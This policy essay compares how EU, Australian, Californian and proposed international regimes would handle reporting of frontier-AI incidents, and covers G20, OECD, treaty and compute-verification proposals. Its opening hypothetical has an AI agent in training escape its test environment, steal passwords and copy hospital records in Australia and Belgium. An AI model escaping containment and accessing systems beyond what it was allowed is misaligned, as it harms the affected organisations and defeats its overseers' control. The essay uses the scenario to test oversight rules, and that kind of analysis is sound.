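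Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent in training at a Californian company escapes its test environment, steals passwords and copies records from a hospital in Australia and another in Belgium. Nobody is hurt. Suppose also that Australia has passed its frontier law with a 72-hour deadline, although the bill does not exist yet.

Under separate systems, the company must tell the Australian regulator within 72 hours, but it can describe the Australian intrusion without mentioning Belgium. If it has signed the EU's Code and treats the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to tell the AI Office, though it might argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a model still in training. California would probably receive no report, because the incident caused no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. If officials there treated the escape as dangerous deception by the model, the company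 would have 15 days to report it.

| | Separate reports | One shared report |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Australia within 72 hours, the AI Office within 120, California perhaps never | Australia and the AI Office within 72 hours, and California if it took part |
| Contents | The effects in each place | One account of what the agent did and a list of the countries affected |
| Legal category | The company picks one under each law | Each regulator applies its own law to the same facts |
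| Further questions | Each regulator sends its own | One regulator collects the answers for all |
| Test of the repair | Each regulator arranges one or does without | One institute runs it and the others can rely on it |
| Penalties | Each regulator decides | Each regulator decides |
| Official statistics | Two incidents, one or none, depending on the source | One incident with one case number |

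The AI Office would get its notice two days sooner. That matters if the stolen passwords still work, or if other hospitals use the same vulnerable software. Both regulators would also know from the start that one agent was responsible for both intrusions, so they would look for a fault at the developer as well as at the hospitals.

The two governments would have to prepare for this before the incident. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 names only American bodies as recipients of incident reports. The developer could get around both limits by sending the same form to every regulator itself, but it may not know every country its agent reached. A regulator that discovers a victim in another country therefore needs permission to pass on a warning. The form should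 also keep the details of unrepaired security holes in a restricted section, because each additional recipient could leak them.

### Which bodies could run such a system?

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20, a group of large economies, created in 2009 after the banking crisis. The financial board coordinates the work of national financial authorities and the bodies that write international standards (Dayanc, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*). It can't fine banks, but each year it names those whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators then require them to hold more capital.

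An AI board could similarly name the most important developers and leave national regulators to impose duties on them. But financial regulators already had legal powers over their banks. Most governments have no such powers over frontier developers, and without frontier laws the board's members would have little to coordinate.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more ambitious body that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This would go further than the financial board, which leaves inspections to national authorities, and the AI board would need testers and early access to American models. No such body existed when Solomon discussed it with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and no launch was publicly known by early December. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners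 on AI safety, minister says* reports that Solomon pointed to domestic legislation when asked whether Canada was leading the effort.

The Financial Stability Board has itself begun to deal with AI. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers in August that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, 2026, *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*). In November Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation on testing new models, the Cyprus Mail reported.

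Britain's plan has a timetable. The country takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the United Nations in September that the group would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He later told his party's conference that Britain would develop a "new global code", as Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, recounts. By the end of November he was calling the agreement a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims:

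- people keep control of AI, can tell when it goes wrong and can step in
- developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The second and third aims closely match duties in the targeted laws. Burnham's model for the compact is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles for each country to put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). If the compact works the same way, it will bind developers only where a government turns it into law. Britain would then be asking others for independent checks that its own law doesn't require.

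The AI Security Institute has promised to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham wants leaders to approve the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But bdnews24's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports that he has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

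Agreement will be difficult. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions inside its own government. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. The British government has spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A coalition without the United States and China, the two main host countries, could not inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but it could still agree on a common incident form and require it of any developer selling in its members' markets.

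The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented to technology companies on 4 December, are a separate, voluntary initiative. The National notes that they aren't designed to shape a future regulatory system.

The G7's Hiroshima process already offers a common format for safety frameworks. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the process. Companies answer the same questions about how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. A regulator could accept these answers as part of a safety framework and ask only for what is missing. But companies take part voluntarily, and a government won't learn that an incident has happened by reading a general description of how a company handles incidents.

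The national AI institutes are better placed to agree on evaluation methods. Their network began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests of AI agents, including tests for leaks of sensitive information and for hacking ability. The network has no legal power over developers, and China is not a member. Its tests also depend on each institute's access to models, which the US government can interrupt.

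After a summit in September 2026, China and the United States announced their own dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, and planned another exchange by November. The channel could carry an urgent warning from one government to the other, but it doesn't oblige developers to tell their own government anything. Domestic reporting duties would therefore make it more useful. An organization in a third country, such as an Australian hospital, would benefit only if one of the two governments chose to pass on what it had learned.

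### The case for national rules as the first layer of a treaty

Belfield describes how national frontier rules could develop into a treaty system. Governments would first require developers to give notice of large training runs, protect their models and share safety test results. Over time, they could also require reports from data centres and risk assessments before training, and gain the power to refuse a release.

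An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national systems and monitor whether they met common safeguards. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The AI agency would likewise help countries share in AI's benefits. Belfield suggests it could grow out of the institutes' network, starting with joint evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centres.

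The third layer would be an agreement that only countries with a frontier law certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a reason to join that the present laws don't provide. The reason would apply even to countries with no frontier developer, since their data centres need those chips too.

Belfield thinks such a system is feasible because so few companies are involved. He expects regulators to deal with five to ten large developers, and many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has six to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that building the institutions may take decades, and that the case weakens if huge clusters become less important because algorithms improve or developers spread training across many sites.

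Current laws provide only part of Belfield's first layer. SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify the government before training, and it requires nothing from data centres. The EU's notification rule is closer to his proposal. Belfield was writing before the repeal of President Biden's executive order. That repeal shows that governments can remove a layer before anyone builds on it.

Verification is also difficult. Governments can share incident reports without any new technology, but a treaty limiting what countries may train would need a way to catch cheating. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware methods for checking how much computation a developer uses and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Power meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre today, but can't by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. Nvidia's H100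 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia built these counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chips' owner.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. He proposes hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. That standard is more realistic, but a treaty with strict limits on training still probably could not rely on these meters before the 2030s.

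### Does binding coordination need a crisis?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 research paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that rapid progress on governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Schwab and colleagues summarise the obstacles the paper identifies: private companies hold the information about what models can do, rivalry between powerful countries rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce their decisions. According to the Chatham House paper, most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities.

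The paper cites the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, which led to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. One of these, adopted five months later, requires governments to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. It is the nearest precedent for a common AI incident report. But the IAEA had existed since 1957 and had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, so governments under pressure already had a text to adopt.

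The AI incidents of 2026 also crossed borders, and Breese mentions reports of attacks on government bodies in Canada too. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, governments had proposed a compact and a board but had no binding agreement. The lack of an agreement fits the Chatham House argument, since the intrusions did far less damage than Chernobyl and the argument allows for crises that don't change governance. That allowance also makes the argument hard to test, because if a larger incident led to no treaty either, a defender could reply that it was still the wrong kind of crisis.

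Whether or not that prediction holds, they recommend drafting agreements in advance and leaving disputes about enforcement and sovereignty until later. Some institutions could prepare without waiting for governments to agree. The Chatham House paper suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. National frontier laws would also be useful preparation, because officials who had spent several years handling incident reports would know what an international reporting form should contain.

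A third possibility, also reported by Schwab and colleagues, is what the practitioner Hodes calls "convergence through practice". Voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments and standards that customers expect every company to meet. This route needs neither a treaty nor a catastrophe, but it is also the easiest for a company to leave when a commitment becomes expensive.

### Could narrow rules become a ceiling?

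Shared rules could also make stricter ones harder to pass. Once several countries accept the same safety framework, a government that asks for more can expect complaints that it is breaking up a common system. Mutual recognition adds to the pressure against stricter rules, because a developer would have little reason to meet a tougher Australian standard if Australia had promised to accept any framework that satisfied California. A global code that needed American and Chinese approval might start from whatever those two governments already tolerated.

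An international agreement on frontier AI could state expressly that its duties are minimums, leaving countries free to demand more. The Basel standards do this for bank capital, and Switzerland requires more than the minimum from its largest banks. Regulators could also recognise each other's evidence without promising to reach the same conclusion. If British testers found that a model gave limited help with a biological weapon, Australia could accept the finding and still decide that the help was too great.

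Such clauses protect a government's right to go further, but they don't create the political will to do so. The risk that an agreement becomes a ceiling is probably greater for subjects it leaves out. Ministers who have just signed a global code on catastrophic AI risks may find it easier to tell voters that they have dealt with AI, even though the code doesn't address unfair hiring software.

### What four outcomes would show

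If many countries copied the targeted model and enforced it, that would show that governments without a frontier developer can get information, and perhaps changes in behaviour, from foreign companies. If some of the enforcement involved expensive orders, it would also be strong evidence against Leicht's view that these governments will back down. But regulators could each enforce a law well without ever speaking to one another. Showing that the laws had improved international oversight would also require cases in which one regulator acted on another's warning or relied on its evaluation.

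If many countries adopted the targeted model but few enforced it, there could be several explanations. Governments might have wanted to look modern or lacked the staff, companies might be complying without the threat of a fine, or no serious incident might have occurred. One way to tell is to check how many of the incidents revealed by victims, journalists or later reviews had also been reported to regulators. If nine out of ten had been, the absence of fines would not be worrying, but if only one in ten had been, the laws would be giving the public false reassurance.

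If few countries copied the model because Washington objected, that would suggest something different about a treaty, namely that governments wanted the rules but the main host country could stop them. Belfield's second and third layers would then look remote, since both depend on American cooperation. The clearest evidence of this cause would be a bill that ministers dropped after an American threat and perhaps revived when the threat ended. It would also matter which clauses Washington had opposed, because an objection to release controls would not prove that a duty to report incidents was impossible.

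If few countries copied the targeted model because they chose broader laws, it would have failed as a type of statute, but its main duties might still have spread. Brazil's pending bill, for example, is broad but includes evaluation and incident reporting, and a regulator under such a law could join a shared reporting system as easily as one under a frontier-only law. A broad law that covered only the businesses using AI would contribute much less to international oversight. The overall effect would depend on how many of the broad laws included provisions on frontier models.

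The number of statutes is a poor measure of how much international oversight would change. California, New York and Illinois have three statutes with largely the same text, while the EU has one that applies in 27 countries. American companies build most of the largest models, so one enforced American law with a power to inspect could reach most frontier development where it happens. If ten countries without a developer passed such laws, their regulators would still depend on what foreign companies sent them.

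The contents vary just as much, and few of the reporting rules that Schwab and colleagues found had both a deadline and a penalty. A better measure than the number of statutes would be how often affected governments heard from the developer before the damage spread. If 20 incidents in a year each affected a country other than the developer's own, three statutes that led to timely warnings in 18 cases would have done more for international oversight than thirty that led to warnings in two.
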